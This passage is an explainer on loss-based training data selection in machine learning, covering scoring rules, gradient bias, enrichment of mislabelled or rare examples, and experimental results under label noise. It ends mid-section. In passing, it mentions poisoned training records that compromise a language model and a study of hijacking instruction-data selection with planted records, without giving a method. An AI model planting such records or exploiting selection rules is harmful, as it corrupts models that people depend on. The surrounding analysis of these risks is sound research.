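# How Loss-Based Data Selection Affects Label Noise, Outliers and Underrepresented Groups

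## How training can select examples by loss

In ordinary training, a machine learning model goes through the whole data set in random order and learns a little from each example. Loss-based data selection methods aim to reach the same accuracy with less computation. They measure the current model's error on each example during training, then devote most of the updates to the examples with the largest errors, or to those that a second model suggests are still learnable.

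A model can make large errors on examples for many reasons. Some examples are hard and worth learning. Others are mislabeled, are pure noise, belong to a group that the data barely cover, or come from an attacker. A rule that ranks examples only by the size of the error puts all of these near the top. Most of the direct evidence on the effects of such rules comes from classifiers, which assign an image or a text to one of a fixed set of classes.

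### Loss, gradient steps, batches and epochs

A training example for a classifier is a pair: an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "frog". The model's output is a probability for each possible label. The loss is a number that measures how poorly this output fits the label, and for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy,

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. If the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, the loss on the photograph is about 0.1; if it gives "frog" only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. The formula contains the recorded label, which need not be the true one. A language model has a loss of the same kind for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on a passage is the average over the tokens.

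Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A forward pass runs some examples through the model and yields their losses. A backward pass then computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (average gradient over the batch),

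where η is the learning rate and the batch is the set of examples behind that one step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an epoch takes about 390 steps. Under uniform selection, which draws examples at random, every image takes part in one step per epoch.

The backward pass takes most of the computation in training. Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, put its computation at about twice that of the forward pass, because a convolutional layer performs one convolution in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Skipping the backward pass for an example therefore saves about two thirds of the computation on that example.

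### The selection loop

Online batch selection puts a filter between the two passes. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, describe the loop in a simple form. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a large candidate batch at random from the training data.
2. Run a forward pass on all the candidates and record the loss of each.
3. Turn the losses into scores.
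4. Keep the candidates with the highest scores, up to the size of an ordinary batch.
5. Compute the gradient on those examples only, update the model, and draw the next candidate batch.

Examples that aren't selected stay in the data set and are considered again in the next epoch, when their scores may be different because the model has changed. The share of candidates to keep is a setting, which has ranged from a tenth to half in published experiments.

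### Scoring rules

The oldest rule ranks examples by training loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, did this without a candidate batch. They sorted all N training examples from the highest latest known loss to the lowest and gave the example at rank i a selection probability proportional to

exp(−i × log(s) / N),

so that the top example was about s times as likely to enter a batch as the bottom one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this sped up training by a factor of about 5. The ranking goes stale as the model changes, so they also recomputed the losses from time to time.

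A close relative of the loss is the gradient norm, the length of an example's own gradient, which indicates how far that example alone would move the parameters. Computing it exactly for every candidate costs too much. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, replaced it with an upper bound that needs only a forward pass:

score(x, y) ∝ ‖∇z L(x, y)‖,

where z is the output of the last layer before it becomes probabilities. With cross-entropy, this gradient is simply the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. A confident prediction that contradicts the label scores close to the maximum, so the gradient norm favours much the same examples as the loss.

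To correct for uneven selection, Katharopoulos and Fleuret multiplied the gradient of each selected example by a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. On average, the resulting step equals the step from uniform selection. Selection then makes the steps less erratic without changing the training objective. The top-scores loop above has no such weights, so favoured examples count for more. The same is true of the version of Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method that Jiang and colleagues used as a comparison, because they left the weights out.

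Jiang and colleagues' own method, Selective Backprop, decides at random, with odds that depend on the loss. It compares an example's loss with a running record of recent losses and keeps the example with probability

P(keep) = CDF(loss)^β,

where CDF(loss) is the share of recent losses that lie below this one, and β sets how selective the method is. With β = 2, an example at the 90th percentile of loss has an 81% chance of selection, one at the median 25%, and one at the 10th percentile 1%. Averaged over all percentiles, the share kept is 1/(β + 1): everything at β = 0, which is ordinary training, about half at β = 1 and about a third at β = 2. The selected examples collect in a buffer until they fill a batch, and only then does the model take a step.

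The learnability score of Mindermann and colleagues brings in a reference model, a separate model trained on held-out data, and ranks each example by

loss of the current model − loss of the reference model,

so that an example neither model can predict scores low despite its high loss.

### What selection saves

The argument for selecting examples by loss is that many examples become redundant during training. Katharopoulos and Fleuret observe that a network handles many examples properly after a few epochs, and that training could then skip most of them without affecting the final model. Jiang and colleagues found that when they computed the gradient from only the 10% of examples with the highest losses, more than 80% of its components kept the same sign as in the full gradient.

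On clean data, Selective Backprop reduces the number of backward passes needed in training. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on unmodified CIFAR-10 and counted the backward passes needed to reach 1.2 times the best test error of ordinary training. Selective Backprop needed a third as many as ordinary training with β = 2, and half as many with β = 1. Its best error, averaged over five runs, was 4.39% with β = 2 and 4.26% with β = 1, compared with 4.28% for ordinary training.

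Cutting backward passes does not cut training time by the same factor, because forward passes also take time. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time and a backward pass takes 2, ordinary training takes 3 units per example. Jiang and colleagues' implementation runs one forward pass on every candidate to score it, then another forward pass and a backward pass on each selected example. At β = 2 this averages 2 units per candidate, a speedup of 1.5 if both methods need the same number of epochs. The measured speedups on CIFAR-10 were between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the target error. They reached 3.5 on SVHN, a much larger set of house-number digits. Jiang and colleagues expect the method to work best where many examples are redundant or easy.

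Loss-based selection has a weaker record on language models. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found no improvement from Selective Backprop or the learnability score within a fixed computing budget. It then repeated some runs without counting the computation used for selection, so the selective methods could take as many steps as the baseline. Selective Backprop still brought no improvement. The learnability score gave a slightly lower validation loss but worse results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the run took about 5.3 times as long.

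More recent results for selection by loss alone are similar. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two language models on a pool of 100,000 instruction examples and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On Mistral-7B, selection by loss reached 40.0%, a random subset 39.3% and the full pool 39.4%. On Llama-3.2-3B, selection by loss reached 42.9%, a random subset 43.1% and the full pool 31.9%, so the large gain over the full pool can't be credited to selecting by loss. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but they give no sign that preferring high-loss examples helped.

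### Selection during training and pruning before it

Online selection differs from data pruning, which happens once, before training starts. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static methods, which score each example once and train only on those above a threshold, from dynamic methods, which recompute the scores at each step from the current state of the model. However, *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025) classes online batch selection as a special type of pruning within each batch.

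Pruning produces a fixed data set that anyone with access can inspect before training, and the examples it removes have no influence on the model. Online selection keeps the whole data set, and an example's influence depends on how often it is selected. Online selection can also partly correct itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that if training skips an easy example for several epochs, its loss may rise again, making it likely to be selected. A pruned example can't return to training, so experiments on pruning are only indirect evidence about online selection.

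The contrast shrinks when training makes less than one full pass over the data, which Mindermann and colleagues describe as common with web-scraped data. Each example is then considered for selection at most once, and the model never trains on it if it isn't selected.

### Current use

Google DeepMind used online selection in SigLIP 2, a family of openly released models that match images with text. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two smallest models had an extra final training stage of 4 billion examples. At each step, the method scored about 64,000 image-text pairs by learnability, using a larger SigLIP 2 model as the reference, and kept a batch of 32,000. For one of the two models, it discarded three quarters of the candidates instead of half.

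Most pipelines for pretraining large language models still filter the text once beforehand, as Wang and colleagues note, but research on online selection is active. *BLADE* (2026), from JD.com and the University of Oxford among others, applies the loop to individual tokens. It trains only on the tokens with the largest loss gap to a reference model, which it periodically resets to the current model and retrains briefly. The other tokens serve only as context. Liang and colleagues' DataFlex, an open-source training framework, offers selection by loss as a configuration option. Other new methods score candidates by their gradients, including OPUS for pretraining and Tang, Zhang and colleagues' *PRISM* (2026) for fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) lists further uses in reinforcement learning and in training vision-language models,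 and points out that the older criteria, which prefer large losses or gradients, also pick out corrupted data.

### Why an example can have high loss

Corrupted data is only one of the possibilities. An example may have high loss for any of these reasons:

- The model has not learned it yet. Early in training this is true of almost everything, and it is the case that designers of high-loss rules have in mind.
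- It is rare. The label is right and the example is learnable, but the data contain few others like it.
- It is ambiguous. If two labels fit an image equally well and annotators split evenly between them, the average loss on such images cannot fall below log 2, about 0.7, unless the model memorizes individual labels.
- It is mislabelled. The better the model understands the input, the higher the loss on the wrong label.
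- The input is corrupted. Hu and colleagues imitated this by shuffling an image's pixels or replacing them with random noise, until a person could no longer identify the class.
- Someone planted it. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites a study in which poisoned records making up 0.001% of the data were enough to compromise a model's outputs. A planted record has high loss only if it contradicts what the model would otherwise predict, and a well-disguised one may not stand out.

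Researchers disagree about the value of rare examples. Hu and colleagues consider difficult and infrequent examples more useful for training than the median example. Mindermann and colleagues argue that an outlier, an input far from most of the data, is less worth learning than an ordinary example with the same loss, because few test inputs will resemble it. Both are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether the goal is low average error or low error on unusual cases.

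The cause of a high loss cannot be determined from the loss alone. Suppose a model gives "frog" a probability of 0.05 for a photograph of an unusual species of frog, and also for a photograph of a dog that an annotator labelled "frog". The loss is 3.0 for both, so every rule that uses only the current loss gives them the same priority. The mix of causes among high-loss examples also changes during training, because examples the model has learned move down the ranking while those it cannot learn stay near the top. Selective Backprop uses loss percentiles, so it keeps selecting about the same share of the data no matter how low most losses fall.

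## How selection changes the mix of data a model trains on

A selection rule that keeps picking the same examples changes the mix of data the model trains on, even though the stored data set stays the same. The model trains on some examples many times and on others hardly at all. The inclusion frequency measures this for a single example, and the enrichment factor measures it for a kind of example, such as mislabelled images or a rare class.

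### Inclusion frequency and gradient bias

An example's inclusion frequency is the share of selection rounds in which the rule picks it. In online batch selection, a round is one training step. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to methods that pick a new subset once per epoch, and use it to work out how selection changes the average gradient.

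Suppose the data set has N examples and the rule picks K of them in each round. Ordinary training follows, on average, the full-data gradient, in which every example has weight 1/N. With selection, an example has weight 1/K in the rounds that include it and 0 in the others. Over many rounds, the weight of example i averages π_i/K, where π_i is its inclusion frequency. The expected gradient is therefore the full-data gradient with new weights,

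expected gradient = Σ (π_i / K) × g_i,

where g_i is the gradient of example i. The gradient bias is the difference between this and the full-data gradient:

bias = Σ (π_i / K − 1/N) × g_i.

Uniform selection gives every example an inclusion frequency of K/N, so the bias is zero. The inclusion frequencies always add up to K, so raising the frequency of one example lowers that of others.

If a rule selects 5,000 of 50,000 images per epoch, uniform selection would use each image in an average of 10% of epochs. Relative to uniform selection, an image used in 60% of epochs has six times the weight, an image used in 1% has a tenth of the weight, and an image that is never used has no weight.

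The formula averages the selections over a whole run but treats each example's gradient as constant. A high-loss rule picks an example mainly when its gradient is large, so inclusion frequency probably understates the example's influence.

Uneven weights sometimes do little harm. If the skipped examples have gradients close to zero, the average gradient over the selected ones points in nearly the same direction as the full-data gradient but is larger, which acts like a higher learning rate. The risk is greater near the end of training. At the minimum of the full-data loss, the gradients sum to zero because the large gradients of a few high-loss examples balance the small gradients of many easy ones. Leaving out the easy examples upsets this balance and pushes the model away from the minimum. Bonbhel (2026) proves in *K-ABENA* that if the selected gradient stays biased, training can settle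 only where the full-data gradient and the bias cancel out.

### How the odds depend on loss rank

Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, derived the exact odds for a loop that draws s candidates at random and keeps the q with the highest loss. A candidate survives if fewer than q of the other s − 1 candidates have a higher loss. In a large data set, the probability of this is

Σ C(s − 1, m) × z^m × (1 − z)^(s − 1 − m), summed from m = 0 to q − 1,

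where z is the share of the data set with a higher loss than this example, and C(s − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from s − 1.

If the loop keeps one candidate out of 10, the formula reduces to (1 − z)^9. The loop then keeps the example with the highest loss in the data set whenever it is a candidate. It keeps a candidate at the 90th percentile of loss 39% of the time, and one at the median 0.2% of the time. Larger candidate batches bring selection closer to a strict loss cutoff. If the loop keeps 10 out of 100, it keeps the 90th-percentile candidate 46% of the time, but the median candidate's chance falls to about 3 in a billion billion.

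Kawaguchi and Lu introduced this bias on purpose. They show that the loop minimizes a well-defined objective, a weighted sum of the losses with weights that depend on rank. When q equals s, this objective is the ordinary average loss. At the other extreme, where the candidate batch is the whole data set and q is 1, it is the single largest loss. Their result is compatible with Bonbhel's because training still settles, but at the minimum of a different objective. Kawaguchi and Lu found that their method consistently lowered test error compared with ordinary training. They also note that small clusters of examples are informative only when they aren't outliers or products of noise.

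### Importance weighting

The correction that Katharopoulos and Fleuret use, known as importance weighting, removes the gradient bias. If a rule draws example i with probability p_i, its weight is 1/(N × p_i), and its average contribution is

p_i × g_i / (N × p_i) = g_i / N,

exactly its share of the full-data gradient. An image with six times the usual chance of selection counts for one sixth as much each time.

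*InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple version of this idea. Before each epoch, the method keeps every example whose latest recorded loss is at or above the mean. By default, it drops each lower-loss example with probability one half and doubles the gradients of the lower-loss examples it keeps, to compensate for those it dropped. Examples dropped near the end of training would have little chance of being used again, so the method uses the full data set for the last eighth of the epochs. Qin and colleagues report that this matched the accuracy of full training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and the much larger ImageNet-1K, with 40% less computation.

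Importance weights can make a large difference when labels are wrong. Mindermann and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and compared several selection rules. Selection by gradient norm reached 23% test accuracy. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's version, which uses importance weights, reached 84%, close to the 85% reached by uniform selection. The weights may not explain the whole gap, because the weighted method also draws examples at random instead of taking those with the top scores, and switches to uniform selection when the expected gain is small.

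The correction makes the gradients noisier, because an example that is unlikely to be drawn gets a very large weight when it is. Bonbhel's method limits this by always keeping the 60% of examples with the highest losses and sampling only from the rest. Compared with an uncorrected variant, it reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.004 but raised the variance of the gradient about tenfold. On a small medical data set with 40% of the labels flipped, the uncorrected variant reached 38.6% accuracy, the corrected method 80.8% and ordinary training 83.2%. All of Bonbhel's experiments use small models, such as logistic regression.

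Correcting the gradient does not always change the final model when the neural network is large. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after enough epochs most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A network that can fit every training example does not have to accept errors on some examples to reduce errors on others. Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales activations within the network.

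The bias that selection introduces can even help. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) examined active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people will label. It found that correcting the bias improved linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks, where the bias reduced overfitting. This evidence is indirect, because active learning chooses examples without seeing their labels.

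Whether to correct for selection with importance weighting depends on why the rule prefers some examples. The weighting restores the full-data objective, including its label errors. This suits a rule meant only to speed up training on that objective, but it would defeat the purpose of the learnability score, which is meant to skip examples the model cannot learn.

### Examples that are never selected

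The correction works only if every example has some chance of selection. If the chance is zero, the weight would have to be 1/0, and no multiplier on the selected examples can supply a gradient that the training never computes. Farquhar and colleagues give the exact error for active learning. If the rule ignores a set of examples entirely, the corrected estimate of the average loss falls short by those examples' share of it:

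shortfall = (1/N) × (sum of the losses of the ignored examples).

The same reasoning applies to gradients, so the ignored examples drop out of the training objective.

A rule that ranks the whole data set and keeps the top K gives every other example a zero chance of selection in that round. Drawing the candidates at random changes this only slightly. Under Kawaguchi and Lu's formula, if the rule keeps q of s candidates, the s − q examples with the lowest loss in the data set can never be selected, because fewer than s − q examples rank below each of them. If the rule keeps 100 of 1,000 candidates, that excludes 900 examples. Many more have a chance so small that the matching weight would be useless. An example's chance can improve only if it moves up the ranking.

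Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make a deterministic selection rule correctable. One is to convert the rule's scores into probabilities and sample from them. The other is to pick a small share of examples uniformly at random. If examples are drawn one at a time and 10% of draws are uniform, every example keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no importance weight exceeds 10.

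Bonbhel tested selection without a correction on 20,000 synthetic records resembling card fraud, 0.17% of them positive. Bonbhel measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative (0.5 for guessing). Training on all the records gave an AUC of 0.9998. Keeping only the roughly 72% of records with the highest loss gave 0.45, with wide variation over five runs, while Bonbhel's corrected method gave 0.9991 with the same amount of computation. When 5% of the records were positive, Bonbhel's own uncorrected variants also scored at least 0.9965, so the failure depends on how rare the positive class is.

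### The enrichment factor

Inclusion frequencies describe single examples. The enrichment factor, E, measures how selection affects a whole kind of example. It is the kind's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool, so it is above 1 if selection makes the kind more common and below 1 if selection makes it rarer.

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, express E through survival rates, in a study of planted training records. Let r be the kind's share of the pool and b the fraction of the pool that the rule keeps. Let S_p be the fraction of this kind that survives selection, and S_c the fraction of everything else that survives. Then

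b = r × S_p + (1 − r) × S_c.

The kind makes up r × S_p / b of the selected data, and dividing by r gives

E = S_p / b.

Since b is a weighted average of the survival rates for this kind of example and for all other examples, E is above 1 exactly when this kind survives more often. If the kept fraction stays constant throughout a run, E over the whole run equals the average inclusion frequency for this kind divided by the average inclusion frequency for all examples.

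E has a ceiling. No more than all of the kind can survive, so S_p is at most 1 and E is at most 1/b. The kind also cannot make up more than all of the selected data, so r × E is at most 1 and E is at most 1/r. Whichever limit is smaller applies:

| Share of the pool (r) | Fraction kept (b) | Highest possible E | Highest possible share of the selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
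| 10% | 10% | 10 | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.3 | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 2 | 20% |

An E of 2 is therefore mild when a rule keeps a tenth of the candidates, but it is the highest possible value when the rule keeps half. SigLIP 2's final training stage kept half of the candidates for one model and a quarter for the other, so no kind of example could have an E above 2 for the first model or 4 for the second.

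If a rule keeps 100 of 1,000 candidates, and 60 of the 100 mislabelled candidates survive, then r = 0.1, b = 0.1 and S_p = 0.6, so E = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Mislabelled candidates make up 10% of the pool but 60% of the batch. Of the 900 correctly labelled candidates, 40 survive, or 4.4%. The ratio of the two survival rates, 60% and 4.4%, is 13.5, more than twice E. Ren and colleagues note that this ratio approximates E only when the kind of example being measured is a very small part of the pool.

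Now suppose that 20 of the correctly labelled candidates show a rare species of frog, and that 12 of them survive. Their survival rate is also 0.6, so E is again 6, and the species' share rises from 2% of the pool to 12% of the batch. The same factor means that most of the model's updates use wrong labels and that it trains on the rare species six times as often as it otherwise would. Mindermann and colleagues found that, with a tenth of the candidates kept, selection by loss and by gradient norm picked more corrupted labels than uniform selection did and, in a separate test, more examples from rare classes.

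Selecting more of one kind of example also leaves fewer places for the others. In this batch, the mislabelled images and the frogs take 72 places, leaving 28 for the other 880 candidates, whose E is about 0.3. The average of all the enrichment factors, weighted by each kind's share of the pool, must be 1. If all 100 mislabelled candidates had ranked at the top, they would have filled the batch and left no place for the frogs.

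High-loss examples are overrepresented less when a high loss makes selection more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose mislabelled examples make up exactly the top tenth of the loss ranking. A strict rule that keeps the top tenth selects only mislabelled examples. Selective Backprop with β = 2 keeps each of them with a probability of about 0.9 but keeps a third of all examples, so errors make up 27% of the selected data, which is 2.7 times their share of the candidates (E = 2.7). E doesn't account for how examples are weighted. With full importance weighting, a mislabelled kind can have an E of 6 and still contribute no more to the average gradient than under uniform selection.

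### Repeated selection under label noise

Zhou and colleagues use the term "sample monopoly" for the case in which a few high-scoring examples are selected repeatedly. To test for it, they gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images a random label, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted how often each selection method used each image. Loss-driven selection relied heavily on a small set of images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these were mislabelled images whose loss stayed high. This is plausible, but the usage counts don't show which images were mislabelled.

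A related effect occurs when a method learns a weight for each example instead of selecting some. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) analyses a method that raises the weight of examples whose gradients agree better than average with the gradient on validation data. As some examples gain weight, the average rises and the others are less likely to exceed it, until one example dominates. This effect is limited because the model learns the dominant example and its gradient shrinks. A mislabelled example is harder to fit, so its gradient would probably shrink later under high-loss selection.

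Zhou and colleagues' own method doesn't use the loss. It scores images before training by how many common and rare visual features they contain, and subtracts a penalty that grows with use:

penalty = λ × log(1 + number of times selected so far).

They prove that no example can stay ahead of a neglected one indefinitely, but the guarantee can be slow to take effect. At the default λ of 0.2, an image that leads a never-selected image by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 1 loses its lead after two selections. A lead of 1 point, the maximum, would last for 148 selections in a run of 200 epochs. On clean data, removing the penalty lowered final accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Since the scores don't depend on the loss, this suggests that repeated selection can do harm even when wrong labels aren't the cause.

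Accuracy results under label noise are mixed. The table shows test accuracy in percent at two selection ratios (the fraction of the data used per epoch). MoSo, MoDS and the method based on CLIP (an image-text model) prune the data once before training, so their results are only indirect evidence.

| Method | Clean, 20% | Clean, 30% | Noisy, 20% | Noisy, 30% | Drop, 20% | Drop, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
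| Zhou and colleagues | 64.29 | 75.70 | 60.33 | 60.86 | 3.96 | 14.84 |
| InfoBatch | 56.90 | 63.81 | 54.49 | 55.67 | 2.41 | 8.14 |
| CLIP-based | 54.10 | 61.90 | 46.05 | 58.34 | 8.05 | 3.56 |
| MoDS | 51.89 | 56.00 | 40.25 | 48.53 | 11.64 | 7.47 |
| MoSo | – | 58.27 | 31.01 | 43.73 | – | 14.54 |

Zhou and colleagues' method had the highest accuracy on noisy labels at both ratios, but its accuracy also fell more than InfoBatch's at both. At the 30% ratio it fell by 14.84 points, the largest drop in the table, compared with 8.14 for InfoBatch. Using the data evenly therefore didn't prevent a large drop in accuracy. InfoBatch always keeps the examples with above-average loss, so it probably uses mislabelled images more often than the rest, but it offsets this by giving extra weight to the easy examples it keeps.

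The InfoBatch comparison needs some caution because InfoBatch reached only 63.81% on clean data here, while Zhou and colleagues list 76.5% for it at the same ratio with the smaller ResNet-18. The table also has no row for uniform selection on the noisy labels, so readers cannot tell how much of each drop comes from the selection rule and how much any model would lose with a fifth of its labels random.

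## Mislabelled examples

The usual argument against high-loss selection on data with wrong labels has four steps:

1. A wrong label contradicts what the model learns from similar examples, so the example has a high loss.
2. The loss stays high while the losses on correctly labelled examples fall.
3. The selection rule therefore picks the mislabelled example over and over.
4. In the end the model memorizes the wrong label, which makes its predictions on new inputs worse.

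Experiments on image classifiers broadly support this when the label errors are random and training lasts many epochs. Some of the steps fail when the errors follow a pattern or when the model sees each example only once, but selection can still do harm in both cases.

### Random and systematic errors

The loss on a wrong label depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 10% of the images in a ten-class data set receive a random label, which may be the correct one. About 91% of the frog images are then labelled "frog", and about 1% have each of the other nine labels. A model that has learned these frequencies, but has not memorized individual images, has a loss of −log 0.91, or about 0.09, on a correctly labelled frog. Its loss on a mislabelled frog is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, so ranking the images by loss separates the two groups almost perfectly.

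Systematic errors, however, can stop the loss from separating right from wrong labels. In one test on handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues took the four classes that a trained model confused most often and changed their labels with a probability of 50%. Half of the 2s, for example, became 5s. The best prediction for an image of a 2 is then 50% "2" and 50% "5", and the loss is log 2, about 0.7, whichever label the image has. The 2s still have a higher loss than digits with reliable labels, so a rule that selects high-loss examples trains the model on a class whose labels it cannot predict any better. If more than half of the 2s had the label "5", the correct labels would have the higher loss.

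Selecting examples by loss or gradient norm sped up training on the clean digits but performed worse with systematic label errors, with 10% random label errors, and on a set of 60,000 generated digits that each have more than one plausible label. High-loss selection can therefore do harm even when individual wrong labels don't stand out.

### How the loss changes during training

Many methods for training on noisy labels depend on mislabelled examples keeping a higher loss than correctly labelled ones. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) discusses methods that treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled, the reverse of high-loss selection. Some of these methods select examples within each mini-batch, and they tend to do poorly on real data because they assume that every batch has the same share of errors.

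The gap in loss between correctly labelled and mislabelled examples doesn't last, however. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise that depended on the image. A fixed loss threshold separated clean from mislabelled images well only early in training. At one threshold, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.49 at epoch 10 to 0.29 at epoch 60. Precision rose, but recall fell from 0.41 to 0.18, probably because the network gradually memorized the wrong labels and their losses dropped. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found that even early in training, some hard but correctly labelled images have losses as high as those of mislabelled ones.

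These results come from studies of noisy labels, not of high-loss selection. Selecting high-loss examples should speed up memorization, because the model trains on wrong labels more often. Memorizing an example lowers its loss, which limits repeated selection to some extent, but training was concentrated on certain images in Zhou and colleagues' 200-epoch runs, which suggests that this can take a long time.

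### Training with few passes over the data

When training makes a single pass over the data, a mislabelled example cannot be selected repeatedly. The selection rule also scores each example before the model can memorize its label, so memorization does not make wrong labels harder to detect. Mislabelled examples can still make up a large share of each batch.

Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing this in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning*, an earlier workshop version of the 2022 paper. They trained small networks for only a few epochs, without the random crops and flips that usually vary the images between epochs. With 10% random label noise, the images with the highest losses were overwhelmingly mislabelled ones on all three data sets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs. Training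 on those images severely lowered accuracy. The runs weren't strictly single passes, but they suggest that the damage doesn't depend on dozens of repetitions.

### Selective Backprop on corrupted images

Hu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of high-loss selection on corrupted data. They took CIFAR-10 and corrupted a random 25% or 50% of the training images in one of three ways:

- Random labels: the image gets a label drawn at random from all ten classes. A tenth of these draws return the original label, so only about 22.5% or 45% of the labels are actually wrong.
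- Shuffled pixels: the image keeps its label, but its pixels move to new positions, with the same rearrangement for every image.
- Noise images: the image keeps its label, but random values replace its pixels, with the same mean and variance as the original.

For each version of the data, they trained a large convolutional network, a Wide ResNet, for 100 epochs with five random seeds. They compared ordinary training with Selective Backprop and with a variance-reduction method, each at two settings. The test images were always clean. The table gives the lowest percent test error each method reached during training, averaged over the five runs.

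| Method | Clean | Random labels, 25% | Random labels, 50% | Shuffled pixels, 25% | Shuffled pixels, 50% | Noise images, 25% | Noise images, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.28 | 8.53 | 13.27 | 4.98 | 6.88 | 5.27 | 6.72 |
| Selective Backprop, keeps half | 4.26 | 9.03 | 14.66 | 5.48 | 7.71 | 5.68 | 8.47 |
| Selective Backprop, keeps a third | 4.39 | 12.28 | 33.73 | 6.31 | 9.95 | 7.18 | 17.92 |
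| Variance reduction, 50% setting | 4.87 | 8.74 | 13.14 | 6.27 | 7.69 | 6.30 | 6.70 |
| Variance reduction, 33% setting | 4.81 | 8.65 | 13.20 | 5.71 | 6.95 | 5.35 | 6.89 |

On corrupted data, Selective Backprop had a higher error than ordinary training in every comparison, and the gap was much larger when it kept only a third of the examples. With half the labels randomized, keeping a third gave an error of 33.73%, compared with 13.27% for ordinary training.

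The milder setting, Selective Backprop with half the examples, still saved computation in five of the six corrupted versions. The target was an error within 1.2 times the best error of ordinary training on the same data. Selective Backprop reached it with half as many backward passes as ordinary training in four versions, and with two thirds as many when half the labels were randomized. It missed the target when half the images were noise. With a third of the examples, it missed the target in all six versions.

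A rough calculation shows why the stricter setting does so much more damage. With half the labels randomized, 55% of frog images have the right label and 5% have each of the nine wrong ones. The right label is 11 times as common as any single wrong label, which helps explain why ordinary training still classifies most test images correctly. Now suppose that every wrong label has a higher loss than every right one:

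| Training method | Wrong labels in the training batches | Frequency of the right label relative to each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45% | 11 times |
| Selective Backprop, keeps half | 70% | 3.9 times |
| Selective Backprop, keeps a third | 83% | 1.8 times |

With a third of the examples, the right label is only slightly more common than the wrong one. In practice, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlap, so the true shares of wrong labels are probably lower. Hu and colleagues confirmed the direction of the effect. When a quarter of the images were corrupted, both selection methods put more corrupted images into their batches than ordinary training did, for all three kinds of corruption.

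Memorization late in training cannot explain the 33.73% error, which is an average of the lowest error each network reached at any point. Training on so many wrong labels kept the networks from ever becoming accurate. The last step of the usual argument is too narrow, because wrong labels do harm while the model is still learning the classes, whether or not it memorizes them later.

### Why the variance-reduction method was hardly harmed

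The variance-reduction method is Katharopoulos and Fleuret's, without the importance weights. It samples candidates in proportion to their loss, but only when this is predicted to make the gradient less noisy. Otherwise it trains on random candidates. With half the labels randomized, its error was about the same as ordinary training's, and it saved no backward passes. Hu and colleagues believe selection was off in most steps. They didn't report how often, but the lack of speedup fits their explanation.

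The method's decision depends on its estimate of the benefit of selection, which is the squared distance of its sampling probabilities from uniform. Heavy label noise reduces this distance. Suppose that late in training on clean data, 5% of the images have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.01. Each high-loss image is then 200 times as likely to enter the batch as each of the others. With half the labels randomized, a model that has learned only the label frequencies has a loss of about 0.6 on a right label and 3.0 on a wrong one, so a mislabelled image is only 5 times as likely to be chosen as a correctly labelled one. The squared distance from uniform is about 30 times smaller than in the clean case.

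The method therefore avoided the damage without detecting any errors. It may not avoid it when only a few labels are wrong, because those examples have high losses and almost all the others are easy. The sampling probabilities are then far from uniform, so the method would probably turn selection on. The method was also less accurate than ordinary training on clean data and on data with a quarter of the images shuffled.

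### Entropy instead of loss

Hu and colleagues also tried to repair Selective Backprop by ranking images by the entropy of the model's prediction instead of the loss:

entropy(x) = −Σ p(k | x) × log p(k | x), summed over the classes k.

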